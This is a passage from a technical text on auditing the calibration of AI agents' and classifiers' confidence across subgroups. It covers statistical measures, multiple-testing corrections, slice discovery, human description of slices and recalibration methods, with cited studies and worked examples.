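If the system is calibrated given those attributes, the average should be close to zero, however well the model fitted the first part. A clearly positive average means the model has found a pattern that holds on new records. In the running example, a model that learned the three gaps exactly would average 0.016 on new records, the same as the grouping loss. A model that memorised every residual would average 0.090 on the records it was trained on, which is why the second part is needed.

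Whether an audit tests multicalibration or multiaccuracy depends on the attributes it uses. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) defines multicalibration with auditing functions that take both the input and the confidence. Functions that take only the input test multiaccuracy, so an auditor checking for multicalibration should include the confidence among the attributes.

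Kim and colleagues used two simple kinds of auditing model, a linear model and a decision tree at most five levels deep. In one experiment, they audited a classifier that labelled faces as male or female. It was 98.4% accurate on images like those in its training data, but on a more balanced set of portraits it misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and none of the light-skinned men. The auditing model was trained on 855 labelled portraits, without information about skin colour.

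The test images with the strongest predicted error were all of women in the first round, and all of dark-skinned women after one correction. After five rounds, the error rate for dark-skinned women was 12.5%. The auditing model had in effect found an intersection of gender and skin colour that no column recorded, although the researchers could confirm this only because the test images had labels for skin colour.

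The auditing model worked from a compressed description of each image, produced by a network trained separately without labels. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier's own last two layers instead, the final error rate for dark-skinned women was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. The test set contained only about 89 dark-skinned women, so these rates amount to one and four more errors than with the separate network. The differences agree with the Domino results, where separately trained embeddings usually worked better, but they add little evidence.

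### Why a clean result can be wrong

No known method can search every rich collection of groups quickly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a task that computer scientists regard as hard. The labels in that task can be arbitrary, and there may be no rule that fits them well. If some rule in a given class agrees with the labels slightly better than chance, the learner must return a predictor that also beats chance.

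A learner that solves this task can find calibration violations. The residuals of predictions with the same confidence serve as the labels, and a miscalibrated group is a rule that agrees with them better than chance. The learner may not return that exact group, but a patch based on what it does return still lowers the squared error.

Conversely, a fast way to make predictions multicalibrated would solve the learning task. If it were run on arbitrary labelled data and the labels in some large group were well above average, the predictions there would have to be higher too, so the predictions would agree with the labels better than chance. A fast way to find violations would also solve the task, because the audit-and-patch loop would turn it into a fast way to make predictions multicalibrated. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must therefore grow at least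 as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

This is no obstacle for a modest collection, such as the 78,124 attribute combinations counted earlier. A clean result then means that none of those groups showed a gap above the tolerance in the available records, whereas a clean result from a learned audit means only that one particular model found no such gap.

A decision tree can miss calibration errors that depend on a combination of two attributes. Suppose an agent is overconfident by 0.20 on deletions in shared folders and edits in private ones, underconfident by 0.20 on the other two combinations, and all four are equally common. The average signed error is then zero for deletions, edits, shared folders and private folders. For a tree that picks the best single split at each step, splitting on either attribute alone gives no improvement, although checking every pair of attribute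 values would reveal the problem. An auditor can test for such misses by changing some outcomes in a chosen group from right to wrong and checking whether the auditing model finds the planted failure.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, at all but a few network sizes, the network with the lowest squared error is multicalibrated for all groups that a much smaller network can pick out. If a network violates multicalibration on such a group by γ, measured as share times gap, then a somewhat larger network could reduce the squared error by more than γ². The lowest achievable error can fall only so far as networks grow, so a little extra capacity can bring a large improvement at only a few sizes.

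The guarantee is too loose to replace an audit. For groups that a 100-node network can identify, a tolerance of 0.10 holds at all but at most 10,200 network sizes. The spillover slice violates multicalibration by only 0.025 on this measure, so it would pass. Lowering the tolerance to 0.02 would catch it but would raise the number of possible exceptions to 255,000. The theorem also applies only to the best possible network of each size, not the one that ordinary training on limited data produces.

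### Ways to measure a violation

The simplest measure is the largest calibration gap in any combination of group and confidence bin. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) replace the bins with a running total of residuals and adjust for noise. RADAR, by Dey and colleagues, includes a test that compares pairs of records and does not require a list of groups.

| Measure | Detects well | Can miss or distort | Several answers to one prompt |
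|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group-and-bin gap | Severe failures in listed groups | Opposite errors inside a bin; exaggerates small groups | Resample whole prompts |
| Cumulative differences | Errors over any range of confidence | Small groups while the overall score is badly calibrated | Assumes independent outcomes |
| Kernel test | Patterns shared by similar records | Anything the similarity measure ignores | Compares only different prompts |

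**The worst gap** is easy to understand but unreliable when groups are small. Take 1,000 separate groups of ten predictions, all perfectly calibrated at 0.90. By chance, one or two will probably have five or fewer correct answers, so the worst gap will be about 0.40.

**Cumulative differences** need no bins and avoid most of this noise. Within each group, Guy and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence, keep a running total of the residuals and divide it by the group's size. The measure is this running total's highest value minus its lowest, counting the starting value of zero. It equals the largest total residual over any continuous range of confidence, so nobody has to choose bin boundaries.

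They then divide by the noise expected if the group were perfectly calibrated,

σ = √(sum of confidence × (1 − confidence)) / number of predictions,

and report the group with the highest ratio. They also multiply the result by σ for the whole dataset, which puts it on a scale comparable with the ordinary calibration measure.

All confidences in the running example are equal, so the measure for each slice is the size of its average residual. The ratio is 37 for spillover actions, 15 for read-only actions and 13 for named-object actions. A group of ten with a gap of 0.40 that arose by chance has a ratio of only 4.2. With equal confidences, the square of this ratio is proportional to the value of the patch, so read-only actions again rank above named-object ones.

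Guy and colleagues tested the noise adjustment on census data from California, using a model that predicted whether each household had a tablet computer. They generated up to 1,000 groups by repeatedly choosing an attribute at random and keeping the records on one side of its median. Without the adjustment, the worst group's score rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after they recalibrated the model, which wrongly suggests that recalibration made the model worse. With the adjustment, the score fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

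Before recalibration, the adjusted score was identical to the score for the full population. When overall calibration is poor, the measure tends to reflect mostly that and gives little information about small groups, so it is most informative after ordinary recalibration. In the California data, the worst group's adjusted score after recalibration was more than four times the full population's.

The formula for σ assumes that outcomes are independent. In the earlier case of ten records per task and a correlation of 0.3, the true noise is about 1.9 times what the formula gives, so a ratio of 3.5 should be about 1.8. Resampling whole tasks gives a better estimate of the noise.

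**The kernel test** needs a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two records are. The statistic is

average over pairs of (residual of first record × residual of second record × similarity).

If similar records tend to be wrong in the same direction, the products are mostly positive. If the residuals are pure noise, they average zero. The choice of kernel determines what the test can find. When every pair has a similarity of 1, it tests only the overall average residual, which is zero in the running example. Suppose instead that the similarity is 1 for two actions of the same type and 0 otherwise. With one prediction per task, the expected statistic is

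0.80² × 0.05² + 0.15² × 0.10² + 0.05² × 0.50² = 0.00245.

Read-only actions contribute 65% of this and spillover actions 26%, because each group's share is squared. The test can therefore detect a pattern, but it does not reliably identify the worst group.

Pairing answers to the same prompt would make a shared mistake look like a systematic pattern, so Dey and colleagues average within each prompt first and multiply only across different prompts. To find out how large the statistic could be by chance, they subtract the overall average from each prompt's contribution, then repeatedly multiply each result by a random number and recompute the statistic.

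With 50 prompts and ten answers each, about 1.8% of all pairs come from the same prompt. Even this small share causes a bias of the same order as the statistic's chance variation, so a test on all pairs can reject a perfectly calibrated score.

For an agent, the task corresponds to the prompt. Averaging within tasks gives a 5-step task the same weight as a 50-step task, so a failure that occurs mostly in long tasks gets less weight than its share of actions.

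In simulations with two groups whose errors cancelled at each confidence level, the test found the problem when the kernel used input features but not when it used only the score. The score-only kernel did better when the score itself was distorted, so both are worth running. On seven sets of calibrated scores, the feature-based test raised false alarms 4.9% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

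A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the remaining error is small. Dey and colleagues give an upper bound for the true value of the statistic. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.012 at best. That is almost five times the value in the running example, so ruling out a pattern as small as the one in that example would take at least 4,900 tasks.

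All three measures require graded outcomes, but Futami and Ishida show how to estimate a violation from more limited data, such as a random sample of successes and a pool of ungraded predictions, if the overall accuracy is known. In the running example, overall accuracy is 0.90, and spillover actions make up 2.2% of the successes but 5% of all predictions. The estimate is 0.90 × 0.022 − 0.05 × 0.90 = −0.025, which is the correct share-weighted gap. The estimate would be wrong if the successes were not a random sample, for instance because users confirm only the results they notice.

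### Choosing the groups for an agent

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for including a group. Some groups, such as medical questions, need calibrated confidence because errors there are harmful. Others are useful because they reveal errors that the first kind does not. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that adding groups can lower the final squared error only if the new groups provide information about errors that the existing ones do not.

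They formed the additional groups by having another language model answer fixed questions about a model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. On all four question sets they tested with Qwen3-8B, the best patch based on these groups reduced squared error on new questions more than the best patch based on topics did. Calibrating on the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics. The reasoning doesn't have to accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as the labels are consistent and correlate with errors. Nobody has yet run this kind of audit on predictions of what an agent's actions will do.

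A reasonable first collection for an agent might look like this.

| Kind of group | Example | Groups | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type and environment | Deletions in a shared drive | 20 | Risky pairs may be rare |
| Tool | File remover, version 2 | 10 | New versions have few records |
| Step range | Steps 1–10, 11–30, 31 onwards | 3 | Late steps come only from long tasks |
| Embedding cluster | Commands that reorganise folders | 20 | Clusters need a description |
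| Trait of the reasoning | Agent mentions uncertainty | 3 | The labels may be wrong |

Like any slice meant for warnings, these groups should depend only on information available before the action. The embedding clusters should come from a separate set of tasks, because a clustering that used the outcomes could produce groups that look miscalibrated by construction.

Ten confidence bins would divide these 56 groups into 560 cells. With 10,000 predictions, a cell for one action type in one environment would contain 50 records on average, and cells for rare combinations would contain far fewer. Using three bands instead (below 0.70, 0.70 to 0.90, and above 0.90) raises the average to 167 and keeps the operator's threshold as a boundary. The tolerance can also differ between groups. A gap of 0.10 may be acceptable for directory listings but not for messages to outsiders.

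Even 168 cells will produce some large gaps by chance, so a violation is only a candidate until it recurs on new tasks. A pass applies only to the groups, confidence bands and tolerances in the audit. This collection includes deletions in a shared drive and steps from 31 onwards, but not their intersection. If the agent is underconfident about such deletions early in a task and overconfident later, the two errors can cancel, and both groups will pass.

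## Checking that a discovered group is real and correctly described

Any search over many groups will turn up some that look bad only by chance. Suppose an agent gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 and has a true accuracy of 90% in each of 200 separate groups of 50 records, so no group has a real problem. The probability of getting 40 or fewer of the 50 right is 0.0245 in any one group, so about five of the 200 groups will have an observed accuracy of 80% or less. The worst will most likely be at 76% or 78%. These groups will look overconfident by at least 10 points, and an auditor can usually think of a reason why each of them should be difficult.

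### From candidate to confirmed group

Before collecting more data, the auditor should freeze the membership rule in a form that anyone can apply to a new record without knowing its outcome. A rule such as "deletions in folders with more than five links" is already in that form. For an embedding cluster, the auditor has to save the embedding model, the cluster's centre and the cutoff distance. If the auditor changes the rule after seeing new outcomes, those records become part of the search.

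The next step is to measure the frozen group on new tasks. Each of the five false candidates has the same 0.0245 chance of showing 80% or less on 50 new records, so most will return to about 90%. There is still a 12% chance that at least one will show 80% or less again.

The auditor therefore has to correct for the number of candidates. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. If that chance is 5% and there are five candidates, each test has a limit of 1%, and confirming a group requires 39 or fewer correct predictions out of 50. Without fresh data, the auditor would have to correct for all 200 groups, which would lower each test's limit to 0.025% and require 35 or fewer correct predictions. A group with a true accuracy of 75% would be confirmed 74% of the time with the five-candidate correction but only 25% of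 the time with the 200-group correction.

Some searches tune an embedding or move cluster boundaries as they go, so the groups they examine can't be counted. These searches need a permutation test, like the shuffled runs that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used. The auditor breaks the link between attributes and results, reruns the whole search and records the largest gap it finds. For an agent, the auditor can break the link by moving each task's full series of confidences and outcomes to another task of similar length. If 4 of 199 shuffled runs produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.025. Each rerun has to repeat every choice that the outcomes influenced, such as the number of clusters, because each choice gives the search another chance to fit noise.

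The binomial figures above also ignore the correlation between predictions from the same task. In an extreme case, each group's 50 records come from five tasks, and the ten predictions in a task are either all right or all wrong. A single failed task then lowers a group's accuracy to 80% or less. With a 41% chance of at least one failed task, about 82 of the 200 sound groups would look bad. Predictions from real agents are less strongly correlated, but early mistakes do spread. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that the decisive mistake had occurred by step 7 in half of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, while half showed no outward sign of it until around step 16. The mistake can affect every step in between. Intervals and p-values should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, and the report should give the number of tasks in a group beside the number of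 records.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor may instead want assurance that no group in a collection is worse than some limit. Separate 95% intervals can't provide this, because about ten out of 200 will miss the true value. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that have a 95% probability of all holding at once. They use the bootstrap, which imitates sampling noise by drawing new datasets with replacement from the existing records.

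1. Draw a resampled dataset and recompute the metric in every group.
2. Divide each group's change from its original value by a scale that is larger for smaller groups.
3. Note the largest scaled change in any group, and repeat a few hundred times.
4. Find the value t that 95% of these maxima stay below, and subtract t times the scale from each group's original value.

Estimates for overlapping groups tend to rise and fall together. The bootstrap accounts for this, whereas Bonferroni's correction treats every group as a separate chance of error. Using 4,000 artificial records and prediction sets with 90% overall coverage, Cherian and Candès bounded the coverage in 1,275 overlapping ranges of one input variable. With 95% confidence, coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of width 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of width 2. The bounds are less reliable in small samples. In simulations,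 bounds meant to hold 90% of the time did so 82% to 84% of the time with 100 records and 88% to 91% with 1,600.

This standard is stricter than necessary for a list of suspected failures, since a false alarm does less harm than a false assurance. Cherian and Candès instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for such lists, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It sorts the m p-values, compares the k-th smallest with a limit of k/m times the permitted share, and flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60 and a permitted share of 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags three groups, whereas Bonferroni's correction at 10% would flag two.

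They applied this to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records on 6,781 people. The best-known earlier analysis had compared defendants by race. When they tested combinations of race, sex and age, the procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25 as having a false-positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

The proof for overlapping groups requires a metric that is 0 or 1 for each record, such as whether a prediction was a confident error. It doesn't cover residuals, although Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work more widely than they could prove. They also assume independent records, so someone auditing an agent should draw whole tasks in the first step of the bootstrap.

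### Testing whether any miscalibrated group exists

An auditor with too little data to locate a group may still be able to show that one exists. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this that needs no list of groups. The test can be adapted to detect overconfidence.

1. On one part of the records, train several models to predict how far confidence exceeds the true chance of being correct, beyond a chosen tolerance.
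2. Sort the remaining records by this predicted excess, highest first.
3. Go down the list, adding up predicted excess × (confidence − tolerance − outcome), and note the highest total that any of the models reaches.
4. Replace the outcomes with random ones that are correct with probability equal to confidence minus tolerance, and repeat many times to see how high the total goes by chance.

If a small group is badly overconfident, the total climbs steeply through that group and then levels off or falls. In the running example, with 1,000 new records, a tolerance of 0.10 and a model that has learned the gaps exactly, the overconfidence of the 50 spillover records exceeds the tolerance by 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.40 on average. These records raise the total to about 50 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 8, whereas by chance it would rarely pass 2. The other records add nothing because their predicted excess is zero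 or negative. Adding up confidence − tolerance − outcome over all 1,000 records would instead give about −100, and the read-only actions would hide the spillover group's overconfidence.

Feng and colleagues tested a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, that predicted death within a year for patients at a San Francisco hospital. They trained it on 250,000 patients and used 4,000 to 8,000 others for each test. The test detected a group whose risk the model underestimated by more than 2.5 points, and its detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. A second random forest was often poor at finding the first one's errors, apparently because the first had already used most of what trees can extract from the data. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of model. Doing so reduces statistical power only slightly, because the loss grows with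 the logarithm of the number of models tried.

The test doesn't identify which group is miscalibrated. Feng and colleagues looked for it by scrambling one variable at a time and measuring how far the test statistic fell. It fell most for age and the original prediction, and a plot then showed that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 with predictions above 40%. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes the same two-part approach for skin-cancer detectors. A group found this way is again only a candidate, because the auditor chose it after looking at the outcomes.

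### What no amount of data can guarantee

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows why an auditor can't check the confidence of each individual prediction without making assumptions about the data. Suppose a method uses past records to compute an interval for a new input, and 95% of the time the interval must contain the true chance that the prediction is correct, whatever the data are like. If that chance is 0.90 for every input, Barber's formula implies that the interval must be at least 0.75 wide on average, no matter how many records the method uses.

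To see why, compare two agents. One has a 0.90 chance of being right on every input. The other is certain to be right on 90% of inputs and certain to be wrong on the remaining 10%, which follow no pattern. If no input ever occurs twice, their records look the same. An interval for the chance of being right on a given input must then contain 0.90 and, most of the time, also 0 or 1 to be valid for both agents. The auditor can rule out the second agent only by assuming that an agent's chance of being right is similar on similar inputs. The result applies to agents because an agent's input is its whole history so far, which hardly ever repeats exactly.

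Requiring a minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider prediction intervals that must contain the true value 95% of the time in every group with at least 10% of the data, where any set of inputs counts as a group. A crude solution is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%, because even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the data, coverage there would still be 95%. They prove that no method can substantially improve on this, and the resulting intervals are often too wide to be of much use.

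Useful guarantees become possible once the auditor also restricts which groups count, for example to a fixed list or to regions with a simple shape. For a list of K groups with n independent records each, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that all K average residuals are within

√(ln(2K / 0.05) / 2n)

of their true values with at least 95% probability, whatever the data are like.

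| Records per group | 1 group | 200 groups | 78,124 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The last column covers every combination of the seven attributes proposed earlier, with four values each. With 500 independent records, the spillover slice's gap of 0.50 would be convincing even among that many candidate groups. A gap of 0.10 in a group of 50 would not be, even if the auditor had examined only that group. These margins are conservative, and the bootstrap will usually give narrower ones.

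### How often people describe a slice correctly

A group can be real and still have the wrong description. Methods such as Domino return a set of examples, and someone has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience and showed them slices, or groups of photographs, in which a model had often failed to detect an object such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. The study used 60 slices, 20 each from Domino, a similar clustering method called PlaneSpot, and a baseline that picked misclassified images at random.

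Each participant looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images and described where the model did poorly. Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that matched each of the 180 descriptions, and found at least 15 photographs for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on photographs of the same object in general.

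| Source of the slice | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. In the baseline, people who saw an unsorted sample of errors still described a real weakness about a third of the time. The study used 15 students and one model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

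Participants were no more likely to describe a slice correctly when it looked coherent to them. Descriptions that they said fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The three people who saw each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of these slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

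Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the methods' search for high error, which may pick out the failures from a coherent group and leave most of the successes behind. If someone sees 20 photographs of skis in deep snow, and the model missed the skis in nearly all of them, they will conclude that the model fails in deep snow. But the dataset may contain hundreds of similar photographs in which the model found the skis.

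The problem is worst when the data contain only failures, as with the failure-grouping tools mentioned earlier. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) groups recorded robot failures by likely cause and reports each cause's share of all failures. Those shares can help developers decide what data to collect, but they aren't error rates.

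### Measuring everything that fits the words

Suppose a search returns 40 predictions made with 0.90 confidence, and a reviewer describes them as "deletions in shared folders". To test a description like this, the auditor turns it into a yes-or-no question, applies it to every record, including the successes, and measures the group again.

| Records | Number | Wrong | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
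| Slice from the search | 40 | 32 | −0.70 |
| All deletions in shared folders | 400 | 48 | −0.02 |
| Those where other documents link to the folder | 60 | 33 | −0.45 |

The first description is wrong because the agent is nearly calibrated on deletions in shared folders overall. The narrower description looks much better, but the reviewer based it on these records, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

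Applying a description to thousands of records by hand is slow. SemSlicer, presented in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), was an early system that used a language model for this. The user enters a phrase such as "Muslim", and the system turns it into a question, adds a few labelled examples and prompts a model with them for every text. Labelling 6,000 comments without human help cost at most $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

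On 26 slices with known members, the best automatic version had an average F1 score of 72%, and having a person edit the question helped raise this to 76%. Scores ranged from 97% for book reviews to 30% for comments about men. Some apparent mistakes were due to gaps in the human labels. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that the system seemed to have included wrongly and judged that 24 belonged in the slice. The automatic version still identified all seven slices where a classifier did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm.

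Labelling mistakes usually make a real gap look smaller. If a slice has a true accuracy of 40%, but 30% of the records labelled as part of it don't belong there and have an accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy will be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55%. But the mistakes can also create a gap if the labelling model is given the outcome. A model given an error message may be more likely to label a deletion "risky", which adds extra failures to the slice. The labelling model should therefore be given only the information the agent had before acting.

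The question may also need revision. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender, found that many merely contained gendered pronouns, and realised they were actually interested in power imbalances between men and women.

### Building new tasks to see whether an error recurs

Existing records may contain too few cases that fit a description, but *ProbeAgent* offers a way to create more. For each failure, a language model proposes an explanation, including the condition that triggered the error. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, the data or the output format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet and stopped without saving the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result in another format. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether the agent repeats the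 error.

An explanation counts as recurring agent behaviour if it has at least three siblings and the error appears in at least two thirds of them. The researchers tested 119 of their 239 explanations within their budget.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error appeared in no sibling | 48 |
| Error appeared, but in fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Error appeared in at least two thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

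Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only 21% met the standard, and 51% described an error that never came back. These had all seemed to explain a real failure, so an explanation based on one run is weak evidence of a wider pattern.

The categories are rough because an error counts for a sibling if it appears in any attempt at that sibling. With three attempts at each of three siblings, an error that occurs independently in 30% of attempts would meet the two-thirds standard 73% of the time. One that occurs in 10% of attempts would appear in no sibling 39% of the time, and the system would then label it specific to the original task. An auditor who needs an error rate should count every attempt.

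Recurrence also doesn't prove that the proposed condition causes the error. An agent that often fails to save its work will do so in the sibling tasks too, whatever condition they share. The system doesn't build comparison tasks without the condition to rule this out. It also doesn't record confidence, so to confirm a silent failure, the auditor would have to ask for a confidence estimate at each attempt and check that it stays high when the error returns.

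### Separating the cause from difficulty and grading

A group can look worse than others because its tasks are harder. Suppose an agent gets 5% of predictions wrong in easy tasks and 40% in hard ones, whether or not the folder is shared. If 80% of deletions in shared folders come from hard tasks but only 20% of those in private folders do, the error rate will be 33% for shared folders and 12% for private ones. This 21-point gap disappears when the auditor compares tasks of equal difficulty. Similarly, GlobeBench's 37-point gap between successful and blocked actions shrank to under 5 points within templates.

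The cause of the failure may not matter for a warning. If the agent's confidence on shared folders is 0.90 but its accuracy is 67%, an operator should distrust those predictions whatever the reason. The cause matters when someone wants to fix the agent or expects the mix of tasks to change.

*ProbeAgent* found 35 groups of failures for the model GLM-5 and six for its successor GLM-5.2, but each search built its own tasks, so the counts don't show how much the model improved. For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran 15 agent configurations on the same five tasks, with 18 attempts each. Failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano.

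Grading errors can also create false groups. If a grader wrongly rejects 15% of the correct predictions in a group with a true accuracy of 90%, measured accuracy falls to 76.5%, and a calibrated agent appears overconfident by 13.5 points. New tasks are especially prone to grading errors. In 1,451 rounds of task building, *ProbeAgent*'s language-model reviewers found 323 cases where the grader didn't test the requested result and 255 where it imposed a requirement that the instructions didn't mention. Basic checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails had rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewers rejected another 638 that passed those checks. An auditor can look for grading errors by having a person regrade a random sample of predictions from inside and outside the group, without knowing which are which.

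Changing one detail of a task and keeping the rest fixed gives the clearest evidence about a cause. To test whether links cause the failed predictions about deletions, the auditor can make a copy of each of 40 tasks and add a linked document only to the copy. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Right with link | Wrong with link |
|---|---|---|
| Right without link | 12 | 22 |
| Wrong without link | 3 | 3 |

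Only the 25 pairs with different results provide evidence about the link's effect. If the link had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 3 would occur less than once in 6,000 experiments. Accuracy falls from 85% to 37.5%, so if average confidence is 0.90 in both versions, the agent's confidence doesn't account for the link.

Adding a document also makes the folder listing longer, which could itself confuse the agent. A third copy of the task with an unrelated document added would test for that. Even a clear result applies only to the kinds of task the auditor copied, so it's worth repeating the paired test on related tasks with different folders, tools and requests.

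## What to do about a confirmed failure

Suppose fresh tests confirm that an agent is overconfident about deletions in folders that other documents link to. The right response depends on whether the confidence is the only problem. If the world model is right 90% of the time in a group but reports 0.99, its predictions may be good enough to act on, and correcting the score solves the problem. If it is right only 40% of the time, as for spillover actions in the running example of 10,000 predictions, correcting the score makes the high error rate visible but doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

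| Response | When it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the confidence within the group | The predictions are good enough, or a lower score will trigger a useful warning | The predictions don't improve |
| Add an input that distinguishes the group | A known fact, such as the number of links, separates right predictions from wrong ones | The system needs that fact every time |
| Gather evidence before acting | A cheap, harmless query can supply the missing fact | Each query uses a step |
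| Send the group to review | People can recognise the errors, and there are few enough cases | Staff time and delay |
| Retrain the world model | The failure is common or costly, and there are enough examples to learn from | It may create new failures elsewhere |
| Block the action | Errors are severe and hard to undo, and nothing else catches them reliably | The agent can't do some tasks |

An operator can combine these responses, for instance by blocking deletions in linked folders this week and reviewing them next month while collecting examples for retraining.

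A new input, such as the number of links, can go to the confidence score alone or to the world model as well. If only the score uses it, the system can warn that a prediction about a linked folder is probably wrong. If the world model also receives it, the model may predict the broken links itself. The second option is worth trying first, because a correct prediction is more useful than a good warning about a wrong one.

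### Correcting confidence group by group

The simplest correction is to replace the model's confidence on a group with the group's observed accuracy, as each patch in the audit-and-patch loop does. If the failure has no sharp boundary, a miscalibration field can provide a local correction instead.

Early evidence suggested that such corrections often add little. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On tabular data about people, such as income and credit records, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated in the groups too. For simple neural networks on this data, the algorithms did not significantly improve calibration in the worst group. They helped poorly calibrated models, but isotonic regression,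 which uses only the model's score, often did nearly as well. The algorithms also need data that could have been used for training. On one mortgage dataset, the split that gave the best calibration in the worst group lowered accuracy by about two points.

The results were better for images and text, where one of the algorithms reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six cases. For images of tissue that may contain tumours, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. But for a classifier of toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it only to 0.043.

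In the same year, Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models' answers. Because questions have no columns to group by, they formed groups by clustering embeddings of the prompts and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The standard algorithm tended to overfit, because a single group at a single confidence level may contain only a few records. One of their remedies was to correct together all predictions in a group at or below a given confidence, which makes each estimate less noisy. They reported substantial improvements in calibration and accuracy over existing methods.

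Later work offers a better algorithm. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. It trains a series of small decision trees on the recorded attributes and the current confidence, corrects the confidence, and repeats with the corrected confidence as input. Nobody has to list the groups beforehand. The method stops when another round would increase the loss on held-out data, and if the first round would do so, it leaves the original confidence unchanged.

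In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that uses only the score, on 24. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. ECE improved for 86% of them, and the median change was a 54% reduction. Some models got worse, and in a later round with 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26% in the worst tenth. The researchers examined a sample of the models that got worse on the second platform and traced most cases to data setup mistakes, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations.

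Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. On 11 public datasets, using the groups Hansen and colleagues had defined, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 54% on average and isotonic regression reduced it by 16%. But the two studies measured the error differently. Tax and colleagues also started from logistic regression on every dataset, so part of MCGrad's advantage may come from adding a more flexible model to a simple one. That doesn't explain the results of the live tests, where the original models already consisted of many decision trees.

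MCGrad can take a table of agent records with attributes and confidences, but its default settings could miss a small, confident slice. To prevent overfitting, the values of confidence × (1 − confidence) must add up to at least 20 in each group that a tree separates. That takes about 222 records at a confidence of 0.90 and about 2,020 at 0.99. A smaller slice would share its correction with other records, so a confirmed failure of that size needs its own correction.

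In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) prove that this kind of method can guarantee multicalibration for every group in a collection if the model trained in each round is flexible enough and the final confidences are rounded to a limited set of values. Their guarantee doesn't necessarily require less data than the older algorithms do, so it's still unclear whether the correction is worth the data.

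The second change is in the choice of groups. Fedorova and colleagues compared corrections based on a question's topic with those based on traits of the model's written reasoning. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for Qwen3-8B on new questions.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Score only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
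| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning traits | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

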